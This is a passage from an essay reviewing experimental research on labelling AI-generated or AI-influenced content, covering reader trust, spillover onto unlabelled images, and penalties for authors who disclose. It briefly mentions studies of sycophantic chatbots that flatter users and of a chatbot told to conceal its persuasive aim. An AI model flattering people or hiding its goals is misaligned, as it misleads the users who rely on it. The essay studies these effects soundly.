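| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered one anyway. The instructions gave them information they did not already have. Because the experiment tested the whole package, it can't show whether the stated aim or the order to conceal it had more effect.

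More information doesn't always help, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings that a chatbot tends to flatter its users. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by less than 0.2 standard deviations and had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

The road-charge writer can't publish her chatbot's instructions, because she has never seen them. She could report that she asked for an angle on traffic and that the chatbot proposed the charge. Readers could not have guessed this, just as they could not have guessed the instructions in the experiment. But it would not reveal a hidden campaign, so it might worry them much less.

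### What a label does to everything without one

Labels on some items can also change how people see unlabeled ones. If a platform marks some posts as false, people may assume it has checked the rest. Misinformation researchers call this the implied truth effect.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labelling some AI images makes people more likely to believe unlabelled pictures. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI images, and asked whether each event had happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by 0.06. Most of that rise seems to have been in belief in the real photographs, which would be harmless, but the sample was too small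 to be sure.

Labels on AI images made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, compared with people who saw no labels, in an experiment by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. The 1,354 participants judged 24 social media posts that paired true and false claims with real photographs and AI images. Labels helped a little, as lawmakers hope, when a false claim came with an AI image. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But people in the groups with labels believed more false claims that came with real photographs, and fewer true claims that came with AI images. They had apparently treated the label as a judgment of the claim, although it concerned only the picture.

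*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports similar side effects from two larger experiments with 11,044 people in all. In *It Works When It Works*, however, labels on political images changed people's views of who had made the images, but not whether they thought the content was true.

If the same thing happens with writing, a surface trigger would do some harm in version A, where the writer puts a chatbot's argument in her own words. Her article would carry no label, and readers used to seeing labels on AI text might assume that a person had thought it through. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier study of written headlines that found no such spillover, so the worry may apply mainly to pictures.

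### Almost nobody has tested a notice about ideas

The case for disclosing influence depends on how readers respond to a statement such as "AI suggested the argument and the author wrote the text". No experiment seems to have compared this with "AI wrote the text" for the same article, though a few studies come close.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, had 786 people rate essays and stories from one to five stars, and told some of them how the author had used ChatGPT. Raters gave both essays and stories lower ratings when they learned that ChatGPT had drafted the piece. When they learned that it had only edited the piece, ratings fell for stories but not significantly for argumentative essays. Disclosure's effect therefore depended on what AI had done, but because a ChatGPT draft supplies both ideas and sentences,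 the experiment can't separate raters' reactions to AI's ideas from their reactions to its wording.

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* asked 727 people to imagine being the reader or the writer of various AI-assisted texts and to say whether disclosure was necessary. Their answers depended partly on how much AI text was in the final piece, which resembles a surface trigger, and partly on how hard the AI's contribution would have been to replace, which resembles an influence trigger. Readers saw disclosure as more necessary than writers did, and the gap widened when the writer let AI take the lead, which made readers keener on disclosure and writers less keen. The writer in version A may therefore feel least obliged to disclose when her readers would most like to know.

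Those participants said what they wanted, which is weaker evidence than what they would do with it. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving people the road-charge article, which cites four favourable studies out of twelve, with either no notice, "AI was used", or "a chatbot proposed the thesis and chose the studies". They could then ask readers how much contrary evidence they expect to exist, and count how many look for it. Until someone does this, we can only reasonably guess that influence disclosure benefits readers. The experiment with the chatbot's instructions supports that guess, and the many null results for plain labels don't refute it, because those labels didn't disclose AI's influence on ideas.

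### The penalty for admitting AI use

The harm to people who disclose is much better established. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, mainly because AI use made the person's work seem less legitimate. This held for managers, employees, professors and others, and for tasks from data analysis to art. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

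Disclosing AI use can damage even a strong reputation. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, describes an experiment in which people heard music attributed to either the film composer Hans Zimmer or a first-year student. Both lost standing when listeners were told that the composer had worked with AI, although listeners assumed Zimmer had relied on it less.

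Some loss of trust may be justified. If a chatbot chose the evidence for an article, a careful reader should want to check that evidence before relying on the article. But in the rating experiment by Li and colleagues, the same essay scored lower once raters knew how it was written. The loss also falls on people who admit using AI rather than on everyone who uses it.

Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it. Whether this gives people a reason to disclose depends on the chance of exposure. The experiments don't give a general ratio, but if, for illustration, disclosure lowers trust in an author by one unit and exposure lowers it by two, she loses less trust on average by staying silent whenever her chance of being caught is below 50%. In version B, a text detector might bring the risk close to that. In version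 A, where the words are her own, the risk may be one in a hundred. Someone who cares only about her reputation would then say nothing, so an influence trigger would mostly penalize people who disclose because they think they should.

Expecting a label can also change how people work. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, people made pictures with an AI image generator, and some expected a label to disclose this. Most of those who expected the label left the creative work to the AI because they feared that viewers would not recognise their contribution. If writers react the same way, a bare "AI was used" notice could lead them to do a smaller share of the work on articles that carry it.

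There appears to be no similar experiment with journal reviewers or editors. The nearest equivalent is the study by Li and colleagues, whose raters also decided which authors to shortlist for a bonus. Disclosure made them less willing to shortlist pieces that ChatGPT had drafted and cut those pieces' share of the top-rated essays. It also made raters disagree more about the same essay, so an author's result would depend more on which reviewer she got. These were online workers judging 200-word essays, and an editor who knows the subject well may rely less on cues like disclosure. Still, the finding gives some support to Hosseini and colleagues' proposal to hide notes about writing help from reviewers until after publication.

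### Compulsory statements and gentler wording

People who avoid AI have little reason to say so. Carnevale's second experiment described an advertising employee with a reputation for creativity. Saying that she used AI in her creative work damaged that reputation, but saying that she avoided AI did not improve it compared with saying nothing. Voluntary "no use" statements will therefore probably be rare, so readers will learn little from a missing one.

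Outlets that don't use AI may still be hurt when readers suspect they do. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. People who thought the picture was AI-made were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. Labels did little to correct people who mistook the real photograph for AI. Some of them may have doubted the photograph because they already disliked the outlet.

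If every author had to answer, some who would otherwise stay silent would disclose their AI use rather than lie. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less even when disclosure was mandatory. But participants judged individual people who disclosed, so the experiments can't show what happens once everyone fills in the same form.

There are hints that the penalty would shrink. In the British news experiment, the label did less damage among people who had just read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI writing less mainly when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI-made and human writing. Admitting AI use would no longer set an author apart if almost every author reported some, but if almost every author claimed none, the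 few honest users would stand out more than they do now.

Wording probably matters less than authors would like. Schilke and Reimann tried several ways of framing the disclosure, and none prevented the loss of trust. *More Than Saying "It's AI"* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. In its four advertising studies, people liked AI-made advertisements more when the notice explained AI's role clearly, and the benefit grew when the advertisement signalled that it complied with regulations. The two results are compatible because Le and colleagues mostly compared clearer disclosure with vaguer disclosure, rather than with no disclosure. A precise statement may hurt an author less than "made with AI" but more than saying nothing.

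### When nearly everything carries a label

If nearly all work involves some AI, readers learn almost nothing from a general notice, even a true one. Suppose 95 of every 100 articles on a site carry the words "AI was used", and a chatbot supplied the thesis in 20 of those 95. A reader who knows only these figures would put the chance that a chatbot supplied a given article's thesis at 20% before seeing the notice and 21% after.

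Readers who see the same notice everywhere may start to ignore it. A broad rule covering AI's influence on reasoning would lead to this sooner than a rule covering only AI-produced media, because people who write every word themselves may still have asked a chatbot what to read. It would also cover the most minor uses, such as asking whether a study is out of date. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their far more informative notice might lose its effect with repetition.

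Disclosing particular tasks avoids this problem. If the same site asked each author whether AI had proposed the thesis, the answer would be yes for 20 articles and no for 80, no matter how many of the 80 had used AI to fix commas. Raters of argumentative essays responded differently to AI drafting and AI editing, so at least some readers can use such a distinction.

The German participants reacted identically to "AI-generated" and "Misleading", which suggests that people scrolling through pictures notice a label without reading it. A task-based statement would probably be more useful to someone reading a long article or reviewing a paper, who has time to read it.

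Graded scales also make it easier for authors to understate AI's help. A writer who has to rate that help with ideas as "low", "medium" or "high" knows that readers will trust her less if she admits to it. If a chatbot proposed her thesis and she spent weeks improving it, she can tell herself that the help was "low". A yes-or-no question about whether a chatbot proposed the thesis makes this harder.
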